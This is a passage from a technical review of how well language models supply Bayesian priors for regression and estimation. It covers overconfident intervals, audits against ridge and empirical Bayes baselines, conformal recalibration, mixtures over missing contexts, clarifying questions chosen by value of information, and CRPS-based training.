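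Either the elicited prior misrepresents what the model has learned, or the model fails to use that knowledge when it predicts. Capstick and colleagues favour the second explanation. The accuracy of the elicited priors supports it for the means but provides little evidence about the widths. The random feature values also ranged from −5 to 5 standard deviations, far beyond those of most real patients, and cautious predictions for such extreme cases would push the implied coefficients towards zero.

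### A stricter comparison

The standard normal prior is a weak baseline. With ten uncorrelated variables, it implies a variance of about 10 for the predictions, while the rescaled outcome has a variance of 1. Any prior concentrated nearer zero should do better with little data, whether or not it reflects knowledge about the variables.

In their November 2026 audit, Zou and Liu included ridge regression and empirical Bayes, which use zero-centred priors and rely on the data to set how strongly the coefficients are pulled towards zero. One version of empirical Bayes sets a separate strength for each coefficient. These methods use no knowledge of what the variables mean.

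The audit covered six main datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 supplied three replies to a fixed prompt for five of them, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied replies for all six. To rule out memorised data, Zou and Liu assembled 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after both models' training data ended. They also built a stress test with randomly chosen true coefficients, which no amount of knowledge could predict. For the four datasets with a numeric outcome, they drew 100 random training samples at each sample size and gave every method the same ones. With 20 observations, the prediction errors were:

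| Dataset and source of the prior | Standard normal prior | Best zero-centred prior | Elicited prior | Elicited compared with best zero-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, simulated outcomes (Claude) | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression (Claude) | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| New York house sales (Gemini) | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, real prices (Claude) | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

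On the diabetes data, the elicited prior beats the standard normal by 13%, but it beats the best adaptive prior by less than 1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit there comes from shrinking the coefficients, which doesn't require a language model.

A few extreme test points account for much of the elicited prior's largest gain, in New York, and its largest loss, on real California prices. When Zou and Liu excluded test points far from the training data, the elicited prior became the best method on the California prices, and its advantage in New York almost disappeared (0.954 compared with 0.956). It still estimated the New York coefficients 25% more accurately. The gain in New York predictions also shrank as the number of observations grew, from 5.8% with 20 to 2.2% with 50, and was gone by 100.

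The other two datasets have yes-or-no outcomes. On breast cancer diagnosis, Claude's prior reduced the log penalty by 11.5% compared with the standard normal prior, while Gemini's increased it by 15.9%. On the stress test, Claude's prior increased the penalty by 15.1%.

Zou and Liu then used a selection rule fixed in advance to choose 18 further problems, and elicited the priors from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The elicited prior beat the best zero-centred prior by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, differed little from it on eight, and was worse by 8.8% to 57% on four. Two of those four use synthetic data whose descriptions do not explain how the numbers were generated. One of these, a simulated pollen dataset, had the worst result of all, so a misleading description can hurt performance by more than a good one improves it.

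### Coverage after the data arrive

The priors were overconfident to different degrees before they were updated with any data. Summed across four datasets with 34 coefficients in total, Zou and Liu's results show that the stated 95% intervals contained 25 of the true values for Claude Opus 4.7 (74%), 19 for Gemini 3 Flash (56%) and 17 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (50%). Six of the 34 coefficients come from the stress test, where a miss is not evidence of poor knowledge, but excluding them changes the figures little.

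The data did not repair this. The table shows how many of the true coefficients lay inside 90% posterior intervals:

| Prior and number of observations | California, simulated | Diabetes | New York | California, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal, 20 | 90% | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| Standard normal, 50 | 88% | 93% | 90% | 84% |
| Elicited, 20 | 66% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| Elicited, 50 | 73% | 75% | 62% | 65% |

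Coverage is low even on the New York data, where the elicited prior helped most. It is hardly better with 50 observations than with 20. A researcher who checked only the predictions would probably miss the overconfidence, because 90% intervals for new outcomes contained 88% of them with the elicited prior and 89% with the standard normal prior. Most of the uncertainty about a single house price is noise, which is the same under every prior. The overconfidence matters to someone who wants to know how much an extra bathroom adds to the price.

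### Why mixing paraphrases need not represent missing context

With equal weights, the variance of an AutoElicit mixture is

mixture variance = average of σₖ² + variance of the means μₖ

As in Rubin's rule, the second term includes the differences between countries only if the model assumes different countries for different paraphrases. But every paraphrase leaves out the same facts, so a model that assumes the United States for one may well assume it for all 100.

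To measure how much the errors vary between replies, Zou and Liu listed each reply's errors in all the coefficients, then correlated the lists. A correlation near 1 means that the replies are too high and too low on the same coefficients. For the simulated California data, the average correlation was 0.993 between paraphrases and 0.986 between repeated runs of one prompt. For the diabetes data, the averages were 0.971 and 0.987, respectively. Paraphrasing a prompt therefore provides about as much new information as running it again.

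Averaging replies reduces error very little when their errors are highly correlated. If the errors of 100 replies have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.97, the variance of their average is 0.97 + 0.03/100, or about 97%, of the variance of a single error. Averaging the 100 replies therefore reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.03 independent ones. Averaging 60 replies to 20 model-written paraphrases gave slightly better guesses than the original prompt on the diabetes data, but worse ones on the simulated California and New York data.

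The spread of the replies is also much smaller than their error. On the simulated California data, the variance between draws was about 0.002 per coefficient, while the average squared error of Claude's guesses was 0.15. Combining the draws in a mixture would therefore add little more than 1% of the variance needed to match that error.

Some paraphrases changed the guesses substantially, which a correlation can hide because it ignores overall size. For both California and diabetes, the least accurate paraphrase had exactly the error that results from guessing zero for every coefficient, so the model had probably fallen back on a default. Such variation widens the mixture, but it reflects differences in wording rather than the range of possible contexts.

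Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report the effect of each variable on its own, when a regression coefficient is the effect with the other variables held fixed. High stations are also cold, for example, so altitude can have one relationship with rainfall overall and another among stations at the same temperature. On the simulated California data, this confusion accounts for about 95% of the squared error in Claude's guesses. The prompt listed all the variables, so missing context was not the cause. Zou and Liu also gave Gemini the correlations between the variables and told it to hold the others fixed, but this made almost no difference on the real California data.

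The audit shows that agreement between paraphrases is no evidence of accuracy. It does not rule out that paraphrases sometimes vary the assumed context, because it did not compare questions with and without a fact such as the country.

Treating the replies as independent evidence makes the overconfidence worse. If every reply overestimates a coefficient by 0.2 and states a standard deviation of 0.2, multiplying K of these Gaussians gives a standard deviation of 0.2/√K, and the 95% interval excludes the true value once K reaches four. When Zou and Liu combined Gemini's replies this way, coverage of the 90% regions on the diabetes data fell from 76% with one reply to 10% with twenty. AutoElicit's mixture avoids this problem because it averages the variances.

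### A width based on agreement

LoID, a method from January 2026, takes both the mean and the width from token probabilities. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi (2026), in *What Language Models Know But Don't Say*, give a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The impact of age on disease risk is", and record the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If p is the share that goes to "positive", the score for that phrasing is log(p/(1 − p)). The average score over ten phrasings becomes the prior mean, and the prior variance is

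σ² = α + γ × (standard deviation of the ten scores)

Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi tuned the constants α and γ on development datasets. When all ten phrasings agree, the variance is α, so the minimum width comes from this tuning and not from the language model.

The formula widens the prior when the phrasings disagree, but not in response to an error they all share. The mean measures certainty about the direction of the effect, but the regression treats it as the size of the effect. A 99% preference for "positive" gives a coefficient of 4.6, which multiplies the odds of disease by 99 for each unit increase in the variable. A model could show the same preference when the effect is very small.

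LoID beat AutoElicit on eight of ten datasets where the training sample covered only part of the population, and it recovered up to 59% of the accuracy lost through the unrepresentative sample. Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi measured how well the predictions rank the cases, and that ranking would stay the same if every coefficient were multiplied by ten. Their results therefore provide evidence about the direction and relative importance of the predictors, but little evidence about whether the priors' widths are right.

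### Asking for a more cautious prior

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues instead asked each model for two sets of priors, one moderately and one weakly informative, and for its confidence in each. They tested versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on heart disease and concrete strength. For heart disease, all three models assigned 60% or 65% of their confidence to the moderately informative set.

To score a prior, Riegler and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate that the full data give. If this estimate has a standard error of s and lies a distance d from the prior mean, the divergence is

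log(τ/s) + (s² + d²)/(2τ²) − ½

With s = 0.1 and d = 0.3, a prior standard deviation of 0.1 scores 4.5, one of 0.3 scores 1.2 and one of 3 scores 2.9. Lower is better, so the measure penalises priors that are too narrow and priors that are needlessly wide. The averages over the variables were:

| Model | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
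| Claude | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

The more confident set was worse in three of the six comparisons. Riegler and colleagues conclude that the models are also overconfident about which set is better, but six comparisons are too few to show that 60% or 65% was too high.

Gemini's moderate priors for heart disease were better than its weak ones for four of the six variables. Their average was poor largely because the prior for the effect of sex was narrow and in the wrong place, and scored 18.0. Confident priors thus did well on most variables and very badly on a few, and the bad ones could not be identified from their stated widths.

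Part of the disagreement may come from missing context. In the heart data, 46% of people have the disease, far more than in the general population. Riegler and colleagues suggest that this could make the effects in the data differ from those in the medical literature.

When asked for caution, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the means to zero in their weak sets, which discarded the directions they had just given correctly. Only Claude widened its priors and kept the directions.

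### Letting the data set the scale

Another option is to keep the model's guesses and ignore its opinion of how accurate they are. For uncorrelated variables, the empirical Bayes version that Zou and Liu tested has a simple form:

prior variance = average squared gap between the data's estimates and the model's guesses − σ²/n

If the average squared gap is 0.10 and sampling error accounts for 0.025 of it, the prior variance is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.27. On the stress test, setting the width this way cut the harm from Claude's misguided prior, measured against the standard normal, to about a quarter of its original size. Where the guesses were good, the model's own widths gave predictions that were 0.5% to 2.5% better.

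However, the method's intervals are unreliable. With 20 observations, the 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, and coverage was worse than with the model's own widths on three of the four datasets. One likely reason is that in a small sample, the gap can look no larger than sampling error, in which case the formula sets the variance to zero and treats the guesses as certain. Using a single width for all the coefficients also ignores that some guesses are better than others.

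Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, published in October, keep relative widths and discard only the overall scale. They ask a model for each coefficient 50 times and take the mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ of the replies. The regression then minimises

misfit to the data + ½λ × Σ (βⱼ − mⱼ)²/sⱼ²

This is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance sⱼ²/λ. Langseth and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to four fifths of the data and keeping the value that gives the best predictions for the remaining fifth. If the guesses are useless, λ can fall to almost zero, leaving the prior with almost no effect.

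They tested this on five datasets in which the model had to predict for a population different from the one it was trained on, such as cancer mortality outside the American South after training on southern counties. The priors helped on four, reducing squared error by up to 7.9%. On the fifth, which had 27,000 training rows, cross-validation reduced λ to nearly zero.

The relative widths had mixed effects. On Boston house prices, using them lowered the squared error by 7.4% compared with ordinary ridge regression, while giving every coefficient the same width brought no gain. On the cancer data, equal widths did better (a 2.4% reduction compared with 1.1%), because the coefficients with the most consistent replies were not the ones that still applied outside the South. For four of the eleven Boston variables, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same number in all 50 replies, so the calculated width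 was zero and the software practically fixed those coefficients at the model's guess. This happened to work, possibly because the model had memorised this famous dataset.

### Direction, size and width

Langseth and colleagues also give the best evidence that the directions matter. They randomly flipped the signs of the guesses, or assigned the guesses to the wrong variables, and chose λ again each time. The real prior clearly beat the corrupted ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. However, their prompts included hints about the expected signs of the most important variables, so the researchers supplied some of the information in the prior.

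Other results do not have this weakness. The three models that Riegler and colleagues tested gave the right direction of effect for every variable in both datasets. Zou and Liu made up three problems from physics and economics, including the pressure drop in a pipe, and withheld the formulas from Gemini. It gave a mean with the right sign for every variable that mattered and a mean of exactly zero for every variable that did not, but the sizes of the nonzero means were often far off.

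The models did less well on real regressions. Claude's guesses matched the signs of only six of the ten diabetes coefficients, and Gemini's matched 50% to 88% on six of the external problems. Some true coefficients are so close to zero that their sign hardly matters, but at least one error was on a large coefficient. When Zou and Liu flipped the sign of the guess for the largest diabetes coefficient, the prior moved closer to the truth, so the original sign must have been wrong. The models are probably more reliable about whether two variables rise and fall together than about a coefficient with the other variables held fixed.

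If an elicited prior predicts better than a standard normal prior, that is only weak evidence that it has the signs of the coefficients right. When Zou and Liu flipped the signs of the four largest diabetes coefficients, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 still predicted 9% better than the standard normal, because it kept the coefficients small.

Even so, the evidence is considerably better for directions than for widths. Directions held up in most tests where researchers corrupted them, while stated intervals missed between a quarter and a half of the true coefficients. Relative widths helped on one of Langseth and colleagues' two numeric datasets and hurt on the other. A researcher with 20 observations has good reason to try a model's guesses as a starting point, but not to accept its standard deviations as a measure of how wrong those guesses could be.

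## Repairs: which methods calibrate the prior, and which respond to missing context

A repair for overconfident priors has to bring coverage to the stated level on average and widen the prior when the question omits a fact that matters. The tuned kernel width in the correlation experiment met only the first requirement, because it made every prior wide, including those for precise questions.

### Conformal prediction

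Conformal prediction uses questions with known answers to widen a model's intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko did not use it in their benchmark because it adjusts the output of an existing predictor, so it does not show whether the model can give good intervals by itself. This limitation hardly matters to someone who only needs usable intervals.

Hobor and colleagues applied the method separately to each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They set aside 30% of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest. The procedure has three steps:

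1. For each calibration question, divide the error of the best guess by the length of the stated interval. With a true value y, a guess ŷ and bounds l and u, the score is s = |y − ŷ| / (u − l).
2. Sort the n scores and take the kth smallest, where k is 0.95 × (n + 1) rounded up. Call this score q.
3. Replace each new interval with ŷ ± q(u − l).

Suppose a researcher has 39 tables with known correlations. Then k is 38, so q is the second-largest score. If that score is 1.5, the rainfall answer of 0.6 with an interval from 0.4 to 0.8 becomes 0.6 ± 0.6. This interval is three times as long as the model's original, and the researcher then cuts off its upper end at 1.

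The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is 95% or more. This holds regardless of the shape of the errors or how the model arrived at its intervals.

Hobor and colleagues raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to close to 95% in most groups. By their formula, the new interval is 2q times as long as the old one. Since q was typically between 2 and 5, the intervals became four to ten times as long, rather than the two to five times they report.

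When the calibration set is small, coverage depends heavily on which questions are in it. Each group had at most 100 questions, which leaves about 30 for calibration. With 30 scores, the formula uses the 30th smallest, so the worst miss in the calibration set determines the width of every interval in the group. Average coverage is then about 97%, but one calibration set in twenty would give less than 90.5%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, but the 95% guarantee needs at least 19. With 15, the formula would use the 16th smallest score, which doesn't exist.

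Epstein and colleagues used a version that adds the same amount to both ends of every interval. It scores each interval by the distance from the true value to the nearest bound, which is negative if the true value lies inside. Averaged over three models, the adjustment lowered the interval score by 25% for 90% intervals, 28% for 95% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals. The gain was largest where the original intervals fell furthest short. Multiplying keeps the ratios between a model's widths, so it is better when those ratios are informative. Adding makes the widths more alike, which is safer when some stated widths are close to zero.

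### Right on average, wrong for vague questions

The conformal guarantee holds on average over questions like those in the calibration set, but not necessarily for any particular kind of question within that set.

In the earlier example, half the test questions name the country and half could refer to any of three countries, with expected correlations of 0.7, 0.6 and −0.1. The model centres its interval correctly but always outputs a standard deviation of 0.1. Conformal prediction widens every interval by the same factor, and overall coverage reaches 95% when the intervals extend 0.55 to either side. Coverage is then almost 100% for questions that name the country, but their intervals are nearly three times as wide as necessary. For the vague questions, coverage is 90% overall and only 71% when the table comes from the third country.

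The method can't do better because it has only the stated widths to work with. If the stated widths had been 0.05 for the precise questions and 0.185 for the vague ones, each half the correct value, doubling them would have largely solved the problem. Conformal prediction corrects widths that are too small by a constant factor, but if the stated widths don't respond to context, the corrected ones won't either.

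Calibrating the two kinds of question separately would give intervals that extend 0.20 for the precise questions and 0.60 for the vague ones, with 95% coverage for both. But someone has to sort the questions first, so the person sorting them is the one responding to the missing context. Hobor and colleagues warn that their own calibration, done by dataset, may not carry over to finer subgroups.

Conformal prediction also produces an interval, but Bayes' rule requires a whole distribution. A researcher could divide the distance from the guess to the bound by 1.96 and treat the result as the standard deviation of a Gaussian. If a few very large errors determined q, that Gaussian would be much too wide in the middle.

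### Mixing over contexts

A more direct repair is to have the model list plausible contexts that the question leaves open, give each one a weight, and state a mean and a standard deviation for each. The prior is the weighted mixture of these distributions. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes an early form of this idea, in which a model generates several clarifications of a question, answers each version, and averages the predictions.

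Consider the question "What percentage of adults have high blood pressure?" with no country given. Imagine that a model replies with these round numbers, which are only for illustration:

| Country | Weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.5 | 24% | 3 points |
| India | 0.3 | 31% | 4 points |
| Hungary | 0.2 | 48% | 4 points |

The mixture has a mean of 30.9%. The average within-context variance is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 16, or 12.5. The between-context variance is 0.5 × 6.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 17.1², or 82.3. The total variance is 94.8, so the standard deviation is 9.7 points. The within-context variance alone would give 3.5 points.

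The central 95% of the mixture runs from 19% to 53%. A single Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would have an interval from 12% to 50%, which extends far below the plausible ranges for all three countries and cuts off part of the range for Hungary. If the user says the data are Canadian, the weights on the other two countries drop to zero and the standard deviation returns to 3 points. The mixture therefore passes the second test by design, unlike AutoElicit's mixture of paraphrases.

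The list might leave out the country where the survey was run. If Hungary is missing and the other weights are scaled up to add to 1, the standard deviation falls from 9.7 to 4.8 points and the upper end of the interval falls to 37%, so a Hungarian survey's result would almost always lie outside the interval. This could realistically happen, since the models that Huang and colleagues tested tended to underestimate how many facts a problem lacked. Adding a wide component, as in a robust mixture prior, would give unlisted countries some probability.

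Moderate errors in the weights matter less. With the weights in the table, the interval covers 95% of the plausible values for Canada, almost all for India and 87% for Hungary, so coverage would remain close to 90% even if most questions were about Hungary. But a weight below 2.5% can put a country entirely outside a central 95% interval. The right weights also depend on where the user's data are likely to come from, and a model may have little information about that. For example, weighting countries by population would be a mistake if most users have Canadian data.

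Mixing does not correct errors that all the contexts share. If the model's estimate is six points too low for every country, the whole mixture is six points too low, and the between-context variance doesn't change. Mixing also doesn't correct a stated standard deviation that is too small for its own country. A sensible combination would apply conformal prediction to questions that name the country, use the result to correct the standard deviation within each country, and only then mix. If the correction doubled the three standard deviations, the total standard deviation would rise from 9.7 to 11.5 points. None of the studies discussed here tested that combination.

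### LLM-Prior and the choice of average

*LLM-Prior* produces such mixtures automatically. The language model outputs the weights, means and spreads of several Gaussians, and software ensures that they form a valid distribution, for example by making the weights add up to 1. The framework also combines priors from several models or sources by taking a weighted geometric mean of their densities, known as a logarithmic pool. The mixture used above is instead a linear pool, which is an ordinary weighted average of the densities.

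Using the logarithmic pool for missing context would be a serious mistake. With the three countries and the same weights, it gives a single Gaussian with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The pooled variance is the inverse of the weighted average of the inverse variances, so it does not depend on how far apart the countries' means are. Moving Hungary's mean from 48% to 80% would raise the prior's mean without widening the prior.

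*LLM-Prior* favors the logarithmic pool because pooling before or after updating on data gives the same answer. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property. But when the weights are probabilities of different contexts, they should change as data arrive, according to Bayes' rule. The argument for logarithmic pooling is stronger when several experts answer the same well-specified question.

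The experiments were small demonstrations with Gemini 2.5. Besides the coin priors, one combined two weak and conflicting opinions about a coin. In another, the model had to produce a mixture distribution for the waiting time between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The prompt already described two patterns, centred near 55 and 80 minutes, and said that the shorter waits were slightly less common. The model therefore had to turn a description of a mixture into numbers, which is much easier than noticing that a question leaves several contexts open. The planned check was to inspect a plot of the distribution, which could not measure coverage.

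### Large Language Bayes

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, mixes over complete statistical models instead of single priors. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and a language model writes many programs, each containing a different set of assumptions about how the data arose. Software fits each program to the data and averages the results:

p(z | x, t) = Σ wₘ p(z | x, m), with wₘ ∝ p(m | t) × p(x | m)

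Here z is the unknown quantity, x the data, t the user's description and m a program. The first factor in the weight is the probability that the language model writes that program. The second, the marginal likelihood, is the probability the program assigns to the observed data. In practice, the programs are sampled from the language model, so how often each one appears already reflects the first factor, and each sampled program needs only the second as its weight.

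Domke tested this on five newly invented problems, with Llama-3.3-70B writing 1,024 programs for most of them. In the simplest, a user has recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wants a forecast for tomorrow. Programs that treated the days as independent gave a chance of rain near 36%, the overall share of rainy days. Others gave about 67%, the share of days with the same weather as the day before. An unweighted average of all the programs gave 57%. Weighting the programs by how well they fit the data raised the forecast to 79%, because a single program that allowed for patterns over several days received most of the weight.

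| Problem | Programs that ran | Result of weighting by fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 94% | One program dominated; forecast of 79% instead of 57% |
| Bias of a coin, three descriptions | 83–97% | Many programs contributed; results followed the descriptions |
| A candidate's popularity from polls | 56% | One program took nearly all the weight; little obvious benefit |
| Temperatures in several cities | 72% | No obvious benefit over a flat average |
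| Density of gold along a rod | about 1% or less | One to three programs dominated; clearly better with 150 observations |

These results are plausible, but they compare plots and individual predictions, which can't establish whether the intervals are calibrated. The 79% rain forecast might be better than the 57% one, but one day's weather couldn't show that.

The weights concentrate quickly because they grow exponentially with log marginal likelihood. A program whose log marginal likelihood is 5 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight. If the programs assumed different countries for the rainfall table, a few dozen stations could identify the country, as they do with a mixture prior. With little data, the language model's distribution over programs matters more. Domke shows that the number of programs needed for a given accuracy depends on how far this distribution is from the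 final weights, and concludes that the distribution should be broad. If Llama never writes a program that fits the third country, no amount of data can give such a program any weight.

### Asking for the missing fact

A mixture represents uncertainty about the country, while a question to the user could remove it. The user's time has a cost, so the model needs a rule for when to ask. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard one from decision theory:

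net value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now − cost of asking

When a numeric estimate is scored by squared error, the expected loss of the best guess is the total variance if the context is unknown and the average within-context variance if it is known. The value of asking is the difference, which is the between-context variance. In the blood pressure example, asking for the country would remove 82.3 of the 94.8 units of variance.

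Entropy is a poor guide to when to ask for missing context, because it does not depend on how far apart the contexts are. In the rainfall example, adding the third country to the United States and Germany less than doubles the entropy but makes the question about fifty times as valuable.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The models estimated the probabilities of different user needs, simulated possible answers and asked only if the net value was positive. In 18 of 20 conditions, this did at least as well as the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. With Gemini on the combined guessing and diagnosis task, the rule did best at moderate costs and failed at high ones:

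| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

If a model's probabilities are accurate, a rule that asks a question only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost should do at least as well as never asking, apart from bad luck. The last row therefore suggests that Gemini overestimated how much its questions would help. The rule depends on the model's stated probabilities, which were reasonably calibrated for guessing animals but less so for diagnosis. Overconfidence can also lead a model to ask too little, because if it assigns all its probability to the table being American, the estimated benefit of asking is zero.

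*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a weighted list of about five hypotheses about what the user means. On ambiguous search queries, it gave better answers than prompting GPT-5.4-mini to reason and ask when necessary. Methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated household, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of a user's unstated cooking preferences when given examples of other users. A model that earlier researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

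Ordinary reasoning was not enough to make models ask about missing context. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above the low setting, and other models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of checking whether the question is clear.

Their method also produced fewer clarifying questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a correction supplies the same information. Asking beforehand is more valuable for priors than in conversation, because a prior usually goes straight into a calculation, where nobody sees that it assumes the wrong country. If the user doesn't know the answer, the list of hypotheses is still useful because it can serve as a mixture prior.

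Some methods use disagreement among answers to decide when to ask for more information. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several language models answer a question, groups answers with the same meaning, and treats high entropy across the groups as a sign that something is missing. It also judges separately whether the question is complete. This second check is necessary because models can agree on an answer even when the question lacks essential information, as Van Buuren's unanimous wrong answers show.

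The best evidence with real users comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They removed some of the details from image descriptions and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask simulated users questions, with a reward equal to the share of the removed details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely than the original model did, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. Models can evidently learn to ask better questions, although matching images is very different from making statistical estimates.

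Asking for the missing context removes at most the between-context variance. If the model outputs a standard deviation of 0.1 with the country specified, and the correct value is 0.2, the prior is still overconfident.

### Training with scores that reward honest distributions

Recalibration and mixing leave the language model unchanged, but training could improve the model's distributions themselves. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess scores the same as a cautious one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds to this reward a proper scoring rule for the confidence the model states alongside its answer.

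When a model predicts a number, the reward should also depend on how far its probability lies from the true value. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for predicting how much a change will speed up a program. The model gives probabilities for seven ordered ranges, and the reward includes a version of the CRPS. If the fourth range is correct, the penalty is 1/7 for putting all the probability on the fifth and 3/7 for putting it all on the seventh. A reward for choosing the exact range would score both mistakes the same.

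Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, apply the CRPS to repeated answers. During training, the model answers each question 12 times. For K answers pₖ and a true value y, the reward for the whole set is

R = −(1/K) Σ |pₖ − y| + (1/(2K²)) Σ Σ |pₖ − pⱼ|

The first term rewards answers near the truth, and the second rewards spread. Each answer then receives the reward for the full set minus the reward for the set without that answer.

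For answers of 3, 4 and 8 when the truth is 5, the average error is 2 and the spread term is 1.11, so R is −0.89. Without the 8, R would be −1.25, so that answer gets a reward of 0.36. The 4 also gets 0.36, while the 3 gets only 0.11. A reward based on squared error would rank the 8 last because it is furthest from the truth. Here the 8 gets a larger reward than the 3 because it is the only answer above the truth, and without it the set would be too narrow and too low.

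Park and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the speed and memory use of computer code and three properties of molecules. They took the spread of 32 answers as the model's uncertainty and recalibrated the variance the same way for every method. The average gap between actual and intended coverage of 90% intervals was 0.03 with their reward, 0.15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.42 with a squared-error reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 0.10, so the last two gaps must come mainly from intervals that are too narrow.

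The squared-error model did very badly even after recalibration because its reward pushes all the answers towards one value, and multiplying a spread of almost zero by any reasonable factor leaves it almost zero. The new reward also improved the accuracy of the averaged predictions, and the spreads it produced matched the size of the errors best. It therefore did well on the first test and showed some sensitivity to difficulty, although Park and colleagues did not withhold context from the questions.

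In principle, this kind of training could also pass the second test. Because the CRPS is proper, a model trained on prompts that omit the country, with answers from many countries, gets the best expected score by predicting the mixture over countries. Training on the same questions with and without the country would reward the model for widening its answers only when the country is missing. Training only on complete questions would not require the model to learn this. The method of Pranav M R and colleagues for removing details could supply suitable prompts.

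Park and colleagues trained the spread of a model's repeated answers, so a model could improve on that measure and still report a standard deviation of 0.1 when asked for one. Their model was also small and learned each task from examples of that task, with 6,000 training cases for some tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how a general model would estimate an unfamiliar quantity.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) addresses a narrower problem by training models to draw random numbers from a distribution specified in the prompt. This could make the spread of a model's repeated answers better match a distribution it can already describe, but it doesn't help the model decide which distribution is right.

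### What expert elicitation offers

People who elicit priors from human experts have dealt with some of the same problems. SHELF, the protocol mentioned at the start, is available as a package of documents, templates and software.

*Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) covers three of SHELF's methods for individual judgements. Experts can give quartiles, which divide the probability into four equal parts, or tertiles, which divide it into three. In the roulette method, they distribute chips among ranges of values. Someone then fits a distribution to these judgements, rather than starting with its shape or with a mean and a standard deviation.

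The blood pressure mixture has quartiles of 23.8%, 27.6% and 34.9%, so the upper quartile is almost twice as far from the median as the lower one. These distances would be equal in a Gaussian, so a researcher who saw the quartiles would know that a Gaussian was the wrong shape. The researcher could not tell this from the mean of 30.9% and standard deviation of 9.7 points. To find the separate cluster around Hungary, the researcher would still need quantiles further out or the roulette method.

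There is little reason to expect quantiles alone to fix overconfidence. Renda and colleagues asked two models for five quantiles instead of a mean and a standard deviation, and it made little difference. If a model considers only Canada when making an estimate, its quartiles will also reflect only Canada.

O'Hagan's *SHELF* has a better tool for missing context. Its templates include one for the "extension method", which elicits judgements about one quantity by conditioning on another. An expert could first judge which country the data come from, then the prevalence of high blood pressure in each country. Together, these judgements give the mixture over contexts. The method is designed for people who find the combined question too hard to answer directly. SHELF's software can also combine several experts' distributions by linear pooling, which keeps the differences between them.

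A SHELF group aims to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the experts' discussion. Language models could imitate the procedure, but a discussion between copies of one model is unlikely to bring up a country that none of them has thought of.

### A test protocol

Researchers could test these repairs directly by asking a model the same questions at several levels of context and reporting coverage separately at each level. The NCD-RisC collection, one of the sources that Hobor and colleagues used, would suit this test because it gives rates of high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity by country, sex and year.

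The researcher would draw a record at random, such as the rate of high blood pressure among Hungarian women in 2015, and write four versions of a question about it. The first would give the country, sex and year, the second would omit the year, the third would omit the year and sex, and the fourth would omit all three. The correct answer to all four is the figure in that record. The prompt should state that the question concerns one particular population, since a model could otherwise reasonably give a world average. The share of newborns who are boys could be a control, since it hardly varies between countries.

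Published figures may be in the models' training data, but memorising them doesn't reveal which country an incomplete question is about. Memorising them well would make the test sharper by reducing the within-context variance.

At each level, the researcher would report coverage, the median interval length and the interval score. A further measure would show how far the model responds to the missing fact:

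response = (stated variance without the fact − stated variance with it) / true between-context variance

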